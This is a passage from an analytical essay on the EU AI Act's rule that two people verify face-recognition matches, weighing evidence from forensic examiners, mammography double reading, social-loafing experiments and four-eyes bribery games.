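Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, collected ratings that can be used to estimate the effect of a veto. They tested 57 forensic facial examiners, whose comparisons can serve as evidence in court, on 20 pairs of photographs chosen to be very difficult. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. The examiners had three months, could use their normal tools and rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

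Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, list how many examiners gave each rating to each pair. They use the ratings to argue that examiners' wording greatly overstates the strength of the evidence. We can use the same counts to model two-person verification by treating every rating above zero as a confirmation and any two of the 57 examiners as the verifiers.

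| Who must confirm | Different-person pairs confirmed | Same-person pairs confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner, with any rating above zero | 14% | 79% |
| Two examiners, each with any rating above zero | 2.4% | 64% |
| One examiner, with a rating of at least +2 | 6% | 52% |

The second examiner removes more than four-fifths of the wrong confirmations, as in the invented example. However, the two examiners together fail to confirm 36 per cent of the correct matches, compared with 21 per cent for one examiner. Many of these failures are neutral ratings of zero rather than rejections, but either would prevent action under the AI Act.

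In these data, a bank or police force could not match the protection of two examiners by holding one examiner to a stricter standard. The last row shows that one examiner who confirms only at +2 or above makes more wrong confirmations than two examiners with the lower standard, and also misses more correct matches.

This is the best face-matching evidence for the rule, though it comes from only eight pairs showing different people. The examiners also worked under much better conditions than most verifiers. A steward on a busy evening, for example, has minutes at most to compare a stadium still with a photograph that a search program has already returned as a possible match.

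### Who the second verifier should be

Phillips and colleagues also tested 31 students, who had less training than the examiners. The students' median AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.93 for the examiners. Averaging the ratings of ten students raised the figure to 0.88, still below that of a typical examiner. When accuracy differs this much, a club does better to send a match to one good verifier than to collect approvals from many poor ones. The AI Act's requirement that both people be competent is therefore an important part of the two-person rule.

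Superrecognizers, people with an unusual natural talent for faces, had a median AUC of 0.83 individually, and two of them together reached 0.98, so a useful second person evidently doesn't need formal training. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, a study of professional-style face identification, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) found that selecting people by their screening test results improved accuracy only modestly, and that combining the team members' decisions improved it further.

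Two verifiers with different strengths may be better than two who work in the same way. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared examiners with superrecognizers on 20 difficult pairs from an international test for forensic laboratories. Both groups were about equally accurate, but their mistakes differed. Superrecognizers worked fast and were sometimes highly confident that two different people were the same. The examiners took much longer and never made that mistake with such confidence. A slow examiner could therefore be a good check on a fast superrecognizer.

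Laboratories also submitted answers from teams of two to seven people. These 19 teams had an average AUC of 97.4 per cent, compared with 91.0 per cent for 16 examiners working alone. It is unknown how the teams reached their answers, so their higher average could be due to separate judgments, discussion or better tools.

In the experiment by Phillips and colleagues, pairing an examiner with the best algorithm, which dated from 2017, worked even better than pairing two examiners. Averaging the examiner's ratings with the algorithm's scores gave a median AUC of 1.0. The researchers suggest that humans and machines have different weaknesses and so can compensate for each other. The AI Act still requires the second verifier to be human.

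A face search also differs from the experiment, in which the algorithm and the examiner assessed pairs that someone else had chosen. In a search, the software picks the candidate, so its mistakes can influence the verifiers, and it should not be treated as independent of the examiner.

### Letting two people talk

Discussion is another way to combine judgments. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, tested 60 students on 40 pairs of photographs. Some worked alone, some gave their answers aloud to an experimenter, and others discussed the pictures together at one screen and agreed on an answer. The students who discussed the pictures were more accurate than both other groups. Having an experimenter in the room made no difference, which suggests that discussion improved accuracy, rather than just the presence of another person.

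Dowsett and Burton tested whether pairs do better simply because the weaker partner learns to defer to the stronger one. They had another 36 students judge difficult photographs of male models, first alone and then in pairs. The better partners averaged 80.56 per cent alone and the pairs reached 86.67 per cent, so the pairs did more than adopt the better partner's answers. If anything, the comparison understates their advantage, because the partner with the higher score in a short test is often also the luckier one. On an easier test, the pairs scored 93.89 per cent and the better partners 90.56 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

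The discussions may also have had a lasting benefit. When the students worked alone again, those who had started out weaker did better than before. Eighteen other students who worked alone throughout did not improve. A club could therefore train its verifiers by having them discuss old cases.

In a real verification, a joint answer like the students' would probably not meet the AI Act's requirement of separate verification. A club could have both verifiers record their answers before discussing any disagreement, but Dowsett and Burton did not test this. They also report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the prevented mistakes were wrong confirmations.

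### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast cancer screening has long used two people per case on a large scale. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The aim is high sensitivity, which means finding as many of the existing cancers as possible.

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the case, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. An image can go to the conference when only one of them finds it suspicious, so the second reader can catch a case that the first missed, which the second verifier of a face match cannot do.

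With the error rates from the invented example, letting either person flag a case would miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the correct ones. But it would pass 36 per cent of the false ones to the next stage, because both people would reject only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of them. Screening programmes can tolerate this better because the conference filters out many false alarms before anyone calls a woman back for more tests.

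Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9 to 71.7 per cent for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible or had yet to develop, so no additional reader could have found them. Others may have been visible but hard for both radiologists to recognise, and a different kind of reader can help with some of these. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, adding AI as a third reader, without showing its results to the radiologists, worked better than ordinary double reading.

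#### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether AI could make many of the second readings unnecessary. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) gives its latest results. Half of the roughly 106,000 women received standard double reading. For the other half, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and supported the radiologists' reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. About 90 per cent of these examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

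Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2 per cent, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). Some cancers may never cause harm, so finding more is not necessarily better. The 2026 results therefore concern interval cancers, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

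This 12 per cent difference was not statistically significant, but it was enough to establish that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) notes that the improvement in sensitivity was significant. The detection and interval figures imply that screening found about 80 per cent of the cancers with AI and about 74 per cent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

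The trial does not measure how much a second radiologist adds to a first, because it removed the second reader from most examinations while adding AI support to all of them, and no group had one radiologist without AI. The results do show that AI support can more than make up for the loss of most second readings, so high sensitivity does not require a second radiologist for every image.

MASAI does not show that one verifier is enough for face matches. Nearly all the women in a screening programme are healthy, and MASAI dropped the second reader mainly for images that the software rated low-risk. It kept two radiologists for the images with the highest score. A candidate match resembles these high-score images, because the software has already flagged it as suspicious. Radiologists also learn about many of their mistakes from biopsies and later diagnoses, whereas a club that bans the wrong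 supporter may never find out.

### Independent errors and undiminished effort

The 4 per cent figure assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent and that each verifier checks as carefully as they would alone.

Verifiers who never communicate can still make correlated errors, because some false matches are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 false matches are easy, and each verifier wrongly confirms 10 per cent of them. The other 20 show close lookalikes, and each verifier wrongly confirms 60 per cent of those. Each verifier still confirms 20 of the 100 overall, but on average the two now confirm 8 of the same matches (0.8 easy ones and 7.2 lookalikes), twice as many as in the original calculation.

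This effect was small in the examiners' ratings. Two examiners both wrongly confirmed 2.4 per cent of the different-person pairs, compared with about 1.8 per cent if their errors had been fully independent. But 14 of the 57 examiners leaned towards "same" on each of the two hardest of these pairs, compared with two on the easiest. A search of a large database is likely to produce many hard cases because it returns the faces most similar to the one in the image. Two verifiers at the end of a long shift may also both become more inclined to answer "same", as Carragher and Hancock's participants did.

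The averaging experiments cannot test the assumption about effort, because participants judged the pictures alone, with no colleague to rely on and so no reason to be less careful. If errors stay independent, two verifiers can be considerably less careful and still catch more errors than one careful verifier. Even if each became twice as likely to confirm a false match, they would both confirm 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of false matches, compared with 20 per cent for one careful verifier. But if the first verifier relaxes slightly, confirming 25 per cent of false matches instead of 20, and the second copies her answers, 25 per cent get through and the club would have been safer with one careful verifier.

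## The case that each verifier relies on the other

Comparing two faces carefully takes effort, and the effort achieves less when somebody else will check them too. Suppose an officer knows that her colleague rejects 80 per cent of false matches. If she approves one by mistake, he will probably stop it, so her care changes the outcome for only one false match in five. Checking carefully still takes her as long as it would if she worked alone. Her colleague can reason the same way about her. Neither has to be lazy to rely on the other, because an officer with a full inbox may sensibly spend the time on a task that nobody else will do.

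A second officer who sees only approved matches can rely on the first officer's check, although nobody checks after him. In the earlier example with 500 false matches among 1,000 candidates, the first officer approves 550 candidates, of which 100 are false. This reduces the share of false matches from 50 per cent to 18 per cent for the second officer. Cymek (2024) explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people often miss what they rarely find, a known problem in searching mammograms for cancer and luggage for weapons. If the first officer catches more false matches, the second sees fewer and may overlook one more easily.

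Social loafing occurs even in very simple tasks. People clap more quietly and pull a rope less hard when others do it with them. According to Cymek, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their contributions duplicate each other. A two-person verification rule requires this duplication, since both verifiers answer the same question about the same pictures.

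### Sagan's guards and the free-rider model

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities, and Sagan warned that this could backfire. Engineers add spare parts to a machine because two parts rarely fail together. But guards know about each other and may change their behaviour as a result.

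In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. A single fault can disable all the backups at once, people shirk when others share the job, and organisations take more risks when they feel safer. For example, a football club might feel safe enough to search far more footage once it has two verifiers, which would give them more false matches to catch.

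Norman illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects they missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them. The reviewers may instead have worked hard but relied on the same misleading information.

Sagan's own figures are less discouraging for a rule that requires only two people. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's model of shirking, in which a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards are then 60 per cent effective each, but together they stop 84 per cent of threats if their failures are independent. Three guards stop 83 per cent, four stop 76 per cent, five stop 56 per cent and six stop none. In this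 model, adding a second verifier improves protection, but adding a fourth or fifth reduces it.

These are assumptions, and Bunn notes that no public data show how strong the effect is. If each additional guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, two guards stop 87 per cent of threats, and adding more guards raises that share before it slowly declines. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force and found that shirking alone wasted guards but did not reduce security. This result depends on the assumption that each guard's effectiveness never approaches zero, so that hiring enough guards eventually works.

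Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, explains shirking as a free-rider problem. Each member of a team checks for errors, which takes effort, and all receive the same punishment if an error gets through. The more colleagues a member has, the less their own effort reduces the risk of punishment, so everyone checks less carefully. Heavier punishment makes people more careful, but they still check less carefully in a team than they would alone.

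Whether two verifiers miss more errors than one depends on how much effort each further drop in care saves. If replacing a long check with a short one saves most of the effort, people have little reason to relax further, and two short checks may catch more errors than one long one. If each further drop saves almost as much effort as the last, people keep relaxing, and the team can do worse than one person. In Cheng's model, a second verifier can therefore increase errors even when everyone behaves rationally, but only experiments can show how much people actually relax.

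### Two people in a simulated chemical plant

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this at the Technische Universität Berlin. They gave 36 people, all but one of them students, three tasks to do at once in a simulated control room. The participants ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. They also monitored an automated system that controlled several reaction chambers.

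About three times a minute, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To check the diagnosis fully, a participant had to click two buttons and read the measurements behind them. If she did nothing for five seconds, the diagnosis disappeared. The researchers told participants that the system was quite reliable but not perfect, but it made no mistakes during the 48-minute experiment.

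Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner who would sit at the next computer and monitor the same system. A partition kept them from seeing each other's screens, and they were not allowed to talk. The researchers told them that only the team's performance would count. If one partner found a fault, both would get credit, but the other would receive no alert. The researchers explained afterwards that this teamwork was partly staged.

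For the combined score, the researchers counted a diagnosis as checked if at least one partner had checked it fully. This resembles the two-person rule, under which a false match leads to action only if both verifiers miss it. The last row of the table is a calculation that assumes independent checks and no loafing.

| Who checked | Full checks out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
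| One person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |
| Two people, each as diligent as a person working alone | 137 | 95% |

People with a partner made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The pairs' combined total was higher than that of people working alone, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person.

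The numbers do not quite support such a strong conclusion. There were probably only about nine pairs, too few to detect a moderate advantage reliably. On average, a pair left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for a person working alone. If we take the averages at face value, loafing removed only about half of the benefit that two people would have brought if each had been as diligent as a person working alone.

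The change over time is more worrying, because people with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. The pairs' advantage almost disappeared after the first eight minutes. The experiment lasted only 48 minutes, far less than a verifier's shift, so it does not show whether the decline would continue over a whole shift.

In a questionnaire, people with a partner felt much less solely responsible for the monitoring, but they did not report significantly less motivation. Two verifiers may therefore honestly tell a supervisor that they are trying hard, even when each checks less than they would alone.

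### The effect of expecting individual feedback

The 2016 experiment measured how often people checked the automated system but not how many faults they missed, because the system never failed. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier Berlin experiment in which 46 people performed similar tasks and some faults did occur. Those who believed that a partner was also monitoring the system checked it less and were more likely to miss unexpected faults. People in another group also had a partner but expected the researchers to track each person's performance and tell them the results, which reduced the effect.

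Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) examined this difference in two further experiments. Participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Some of those with a partner learned that only the team's performance would count, and others expected individual feedback after the experiment.

Participants who expected to be judged only as a team made significantly fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer faults than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, these pairs did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as often and found about as many faults as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

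The feedback was due only after the experiment, so it could not have improved anyone's skill. Expecting it was enough to keep people checking, which supports the view that the loafers could do the task but had too little reason to make the effort.

The AI Act's log identifies both verifiers, so neither can shift all the blame to the other. But if a club never finds out that it banned the wrong man, the log won't show that either verifier made a mistake. A verifier who expects this has less reason to be careful than the participants who expected to learn their individual results.

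### How much carelessness cancels the benefit

If one careful person wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, two people with independent errors do no better once each wrongly confirms about 45 per cent, because both will then confirm about 20 per cent (0.45 × 0.45). Each would be catching only 55 per cent of false matches instead of 80, almost a third fewer.

The break-even point depends on how good the verifiers are to begin with. The second row below uses the error rate of the passport officers in the earlier study.

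| Wrong confirmations by one careful person | Break-even rate for each of two people | Loss in false matches caught by each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 31% |
| 14% | 37% | 27% |
| 10% | 32% | 24% |
| 5% | 22% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

Loafing cancels the benefit of a second verifier more easily when the verifiers are good than when they are mediocre. If one person already catches 99 per cent of false matches, a second can add very little, so a small drop in both people's care is enough to cancel the gain.

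The 25 per cent loss that Cymek (2018) measured is close to the break-even point for several of these verifiers. Two verifiers who would each catch 80 per cent of false matches alone would together wrongly confirm 16 per cent, as calculated earlier, compared with 20 per cent for one working alone. If each would catch 90 per cent alone, each would catch 67.5 per cent with a partner, and the pair would wrongly confirm 10.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one alone. These figures are only a rough guide, because checking faces is a different task from monitoring a chemical plant. Loafing of this size would probably leave the club with little benefit from paying a second verifier, but wouldn't make its decisions much worse.

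When the verifiers' errors are correlated, less carelessness is enough to cancel the advantage of having two. In the earlier example with lookalikes, if carelessness raises the error rates for easy and difficult matches by the same factor, the advantage disappears when each verifier's overall rate of wrong confirmations reaches 32 per cent, rather than 45 per cent.

The rule becomes harmful only when the first verifier checks less carefully than they would alone and the second does not make up for it. If the first stays careful and the second approves everything, the second's time is wasted, but no more wrong confirmations get through than with the first alone.

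Some experiments with people working in sequence suggest that the first person may not relax much. In a simulated inspection that Cymek describes, people searched ultrasound images of copper parts for cracks and other flaws, and those who expected a second inspection found about as many as those who worked alone. The evidence that the second person relaxes is stronger. In an experiment on checking documents, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed the text, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

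Second verifiers may therefore adjust their effort to what they have learned about their colleague. This is sensible while the colleague stays reliable, but it leaves little protection when she is tired or meets an unusually close lookalike. Loafing may be weaker or absent if the second verifier cannot see the first one's result.

### What the experiments say about trained staff

None of these experiments tested police officers, bank employees or stewards who verify faces. The Berlin participants in 2016 received €15 or course credit, and a missed fault could not hurt anybody. An officer who knows that her mistake could put an innocent man in a cell has much more reason to look carefully. She may also want to avoid embarrassment in front of her colleague. Cymek notes that working with others can increase effort, for instance when people compete or try to compensate for a weak partner.

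The chemical plant task also encouraged loafing. Anyone could reliably check a diagnosis by clicking two buttons and reading the measurements, so a second check added nothing. In face matching, a second check can help even when the first was careful. People loaf less on difficult tasks because they feel that their contribution matters, so a verifier who knows how often people misjudge unfamiliar faces should have more reason to keep looking than a participant who knows that one person can do the whole job.

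Another difference is that participants could skip a check by doing nothing, whereas a verifier under the AI Act must at least open the case and approve it, if only after a glance. The experiments on chemical plants counted clicks, so they do not show how carefully people looked at the measurements.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) suggests that people can loaf without skipping any visible step. The researchers had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, while the other received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were correct until the last quarter of the experiment, when five defects were left unmarked. Participants in both groups uncovered each blurred image with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how long they searched and how much of the board they saw.

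People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups took their time, uncovered almost the whole surface and reported high effort. The researchers think the second group looked at the boards less attentively. If so, a police force could not rule out loafing by recording how long each officer kept the two photographs open. Because the partner was a robot, the experiment is weaker evidence about two humans, but its participants were in a similar position to a verifier who receives a match from software.

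These short, low-stakes experiments may understate the problem, because participants know that researchers are watching and may be more careful as a result. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Onnasch says that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. A steward who verifies matches every Saturday for two seasons may settle into habits that would not develop in a student's 90-minute session.

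Some less direct evidence comes from professionals. In interview studies that Cymek cites, health workers said that double-checking medicine doses can reduce people's sense of responsibility and their effort. They also said that staff neglect the second check when short of time and may defer to authority. These accounts make loafing among trained staff plausible, but interviews cannot measure how many errors it causes or whether two people still catch more errors than one person does. Studies of mammography have produced conflicting results on whether a second reader finds more cancers, and they did not measure how hard each radiologist looked.

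Two trained people can also provide less than two full checks even when neither is loafing. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that the monitoring pilot's attention paralleled the other pilot's instead of complementing it. Both could therefore overlook the same thing.

Norman believes that training will not solve these problems, because they affect even the best and most motivated people. His warning against assuming that professionals are immune is reasonable, but he offers no measurements. The Berlin experiments show that social loafing can occur with only two people and can start within an hour, but they do not show that trained verifiers lose the whole benefit of a second check. The effect on that benefit varied even among students, and Cymek reports several later experiments in which pairs found more than individuals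 despite some loafing.

An organisation could measure the effect among its own staff. Bunn proposes testing how the number of guards affects their performance in the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. He wants people outside the guard force to design these tests, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might be shirking. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. A police force could similarly add known false matches to its officers' queue, send some to one officer and others to two, and compare how many get through. Giving officers their individual results would also provide the kind of feedback that kept the Berlin pairs checking. Officers might work harder because they expected a test, so the force would have to run it long enough for them to stop thinking about it.

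## The case that the rule is for accountability and deterrence

A second verifier might be worth having even if she rarely catches a false match. Two named people answer for each action, and an officer who wants to misuse the system has to involve a colleague. The extra step may also discourage trivial uses. A stadium steward who can confirm a match alone might identify a supporter for throwing a paper cup, but he may not bother if he first has to find a colleague and explain himself. On this view, the second person's power to refuse and to report what she saw matters more than how carefully she compares the images.

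### Laux on institutionalised distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives a legal and political version of this argument. He borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's "paradox of democracy", the idea that people can trust democratic institutions because distrust is built into them. Fixed terms of office, independent courts and the separation of powers guard against officials who abuse their position. Laux wants similar safeguards against the people who oversee AI.

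Overseers can fail because they lack competence, as when a verifier cannot tell two similar faces apart, or because they have the wrong incentives, as when a verifier is bored, short of time or pursuing his own interests. Laux proposes six principles to deal with these failures: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. He discusses the two-person rule under collective decisions and compares such decisions to a jury, which has twelve members partly because some might be corruptible.

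The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act did not explain why biometric matches need two verifiers. Laux suggests reading the requirement as a guard against wrong incentives. He doubts that it makes verification more competent, because two people are almost always too few to benefit from combining their judgments, and he thinks legislators with that aim should have required a third verifier. His point is fair for majority votes, but when both people must agree, two can be enough to prevent many wrong confirmations, as the forensic examiners' ratings suggested.

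Laux's reading also fits the final law less well than it fit the proposal. Recital 73, which took its current form after he wrote, justifies the rule by the consequences of an incorrect match and does not mention dishonest verifiers. His argument therefore works better as a reason to have the rule than as an account of what the legislators intended.

Laux also distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers, who review it afterwards through audits or appeals. The two verifiers of a face match are first-degree overseers. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines oversight more narrowly: an overseer can intervene but is not a necessary part of every decision. By that definition, the verifiers are part of the decision process, and someone else has to oversee them. Under either definition, recording two names does little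 for accountability unless someone outside the pair later examines what they approved.

### When misuse needs an accomplice

Suppose a police officer photographs his former wife with a stranger outside a restaurant and wants to search a database for the man's face to find out who he is. If he needs a colleague's approval, he must either deceive the colleague or ask for a favour, and the colleague might report him. He may decide that the search isn't worth the risk.

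However, Article 14(5) does not restrict running a search, so the officer can learn the stranger's name before any colleague opens the case. Even if he then sends a colleague the match, she may approve it in good faith, because her task is to check whether both pictures show the same man, and they do. The AI Act does not require her to check whether he had a proper reason for the search. A police force that wants the rule to deter this kind of misuse would have to show the second verifier the reason for the search and require her approval before the software displays any names.

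The rule works better against someone who wants to misuse a false match. If a club's head of security uses a vague resemblance as a pretext to ban a supporter he dislikes, the second verifier has a reason to refuse as soon as she compares the faces. He can then succeed only with a colleague who is dishonest, afraid of him or too careless to look.

The rule's deterrent effect also depends heavily on who chooses the second verifier. If one colleague in ten would go along with an improper request and the software assigns verifiers at random, nine out of ten such requests fail. An officer who can choose the verifier will ask a colleague he expects to approve the request.

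### Bribing one official or two

Bribery experiments test whether a second person makes misconduct harder. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants in Munich play a game in which a client can pay an official for an improper favour. The client has 12 points and may offer any whole number of them as a bribe. The experimenter triples the bribe, on the assumption that money is worth more to a poor official than to a wealthy client. The official can reject the bribe, accept it and do nothing, or accept it and deliver the favour. The table shows the results of a bribe of 5 points.

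| The official's choice | Client ends with | Official ends with | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the bribe | 7 | 17 | +10 |
| Accepts it and does nothing | 7 | 27 | −4 |
| Accepts it and delivers the favour | 23 | 23 | −24 |

The official's choice had a real effect on the public. It changed the earnings of four other participants in some sessions and a donation to Doctors without Borders in others. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who delivered on a bribe could expect another. If they had played only once, a selfish official would have taken the money and done nothing. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention corruption.

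To model the four-eyes principle, Schickora replaced the single official with two who had to agree. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't bring agreement, the honest option took effect, so either official could block the corrupt one. In one version each official received the full tripled bribe, and in another they shared it.

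If each official delivers the favour in a quarter of cases, and their decisions are independent, both would do so in only about 6 per cent of cases. But the pairs were far more corrupt than the single officials. The last column of the table was calculated from Schickora's figures.

| Who decided | Average bribe offered | Corrupt deals completed | Share if the first disagreement had been final |
|---|---|---|---|
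| One official | 3.2 | 25% | |
| Two officials, each with the full bribe | 3.6 | 47% | 24% |
| Two officials sharing the bribe | 4.2 | 42% | 22% |

The difference between single officials and pairs was statistically significant, although there were only 28 pairs. Sharing the bribe reduced corruption slightly, but clients responded by offering more.

The last column suggests that the damage came from the chance to reconsider. The pairs initially disagreed about delivering the favour in 32 per cent of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 39 per cent when they shared it. The corrupt official then prevailed in 73 and 53 per cent of these disagreements respectively, even though the honest one only had to stand firm. Without the chance to reconsider, the pairs would have been about as corrupt as one official. This estimate is rough, because participants might have chosen differently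 if their first choices had been final. It still offers little support for deterrence, because adding a second official would barely have reduced corruption even without the chance to reconsider.

### Why two people may corrupt each other

The messages show how the honest officials lost the argument. Most messages were about profit, such as warnings that the client would stop paying if the officials did not cooperate. Only about 12 per cent of the statements mentioned the harm to others. When somebody did mention it, the reply usually favoured earning more, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. The pairs were also better than individuals at managing the client. They tended to reward large bribes and refuse small ones, which encouraged him to offer more.

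Lambsdorff (2015), in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, gives further reasons. Two people who work together develop sympathy for each other, so one may overlook the other's misconduct and then be unable to report it without incriminating himself. Each can also tell himself that a deal must be acceptable if the other doesn't object. A rule based on distrust can also weaken the pride that honest staff take in doing their job properly.

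Refusing can also harm a verifier's relationships with colleagues. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) let participants report their own performance honestly or cheat for money, and gave each a leader who could check the reports. Participants rated leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them more with money in a later game. A second study found this benefit when cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at the leader's expense. Similarly, a verifier may seem unfriendly if she asks why a colleague needs a particular search, and may gain an ally if she approves it.

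Other experiments suggest that communication affects how useful the four-eyes principle is. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, reports an experiment with 177 people in Passau. In each group, one person played a firm and two played officials. The firm had 6 notional euros and each official had 2. If the firm offered a bribe and both officials accepted, the firm ended with 12 and the officials with 4 each. If either official refused, everyone kept what they had.

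Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes, whether or not they could chat beforehand. Both officials accepted in 25 per cent of cases without a chat, exactly the rate independent decisions would produce, and in 41 per cent with one, because they agreed with each other more often. However, firms offered fewer bribes when the officials could talk. The stakes were also very low, because participants received snacks instead of money and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a sheet of paper.

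Horten contrasts Schickora's results with an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch that put the second person on the bribers' side. Two potential bribers, who could not communicate, both had to agree before paying an official. The requirement made no difference when they played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. This shows that a veto can restrain misconduct, although it applies more directly to a company that might pay bribes than to an authority whose staff might take them.

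Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, also found that the principle significantly reduced corruption. They attribute this to uncertainty, and the benefit disappeared when participants could use intermediaries who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept. In a police station, a colleague who knows which officers approve anything could have the same effect.

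Lambsdorff's 2015 conclusion that the four-eyes principle does not help against corruption is therefore too general. The principle seems to help when a wrongdoer cannot predict the second person's answer or persuade her to change it. This favours separate verification over a joint decision, but two officers who record their answers separately can still confer. Rotation, which German banks must already use for property valuers, might help more. Laux recommends it for outside auditors, and the same reasoning applies to a pair of verifiers who work together every night.

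None of these games fully tests the fear of being reported. In Schickora's experiment, an honest official could block a deal but could not report it. A real officer may lose his job if he proposes an improper search to a colleague who reports him, so the experiment probably underestimates deterrence where staff can report misconduct safely.

### Green's objection to relying on overseers

A rule that names two people can also protect those who chose the system. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, but that the policies still make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Suppose a city council has doubts about face recognition but approves it after the police promise that two trained officers will check every match. If the officers catch few mistakes, the promise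 has made the public less safe, because the council might have refused without it.

Green also argues that human oversight lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause. In one of his examples, Detroit officers faced discipline over face recognition while the police chief defended the tool. Under a two-person rule, an agency can shift the blame to a second employee as well.

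His alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. For face recognition, the police would need to test their two-person check before citing it in defense of the system.

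Laux agrees that institutions should test their overseers, but sees a limit to what such tests can prove. People can fairly easily agree that fewer injuries are better, but they disagree about what counts as a fair decision. Test results may therefore create false certainty about whether oversight protects fundamental rights. He also treats human fallibility as a reason to design oversight better, not to give up human control. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly calls human oversight a necessary safeguard but criticises the assumptions about human judgment and institutional responsibility behind the current approach.

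Laux's reply doesn't remove Green's objection to the two-person rule. A police force can measure whether two people correctly confirm a face match much more easily than whether a decision is fair, so it has little excuse for not testing this. Laux himself found no duty in the proposed AI Act to test human oversight.

### Do two signatures divide the blame or double it?

Suppose a club bans an innocent supporter after two verifiers approve a false match. From his point of view, their signatures should not reduce the club's responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes oversight, a measure for controlling a system, from accountability, which data protection law places on the organisation that decides how to use personal data. Employees do not take on that accountability by approving a decision.

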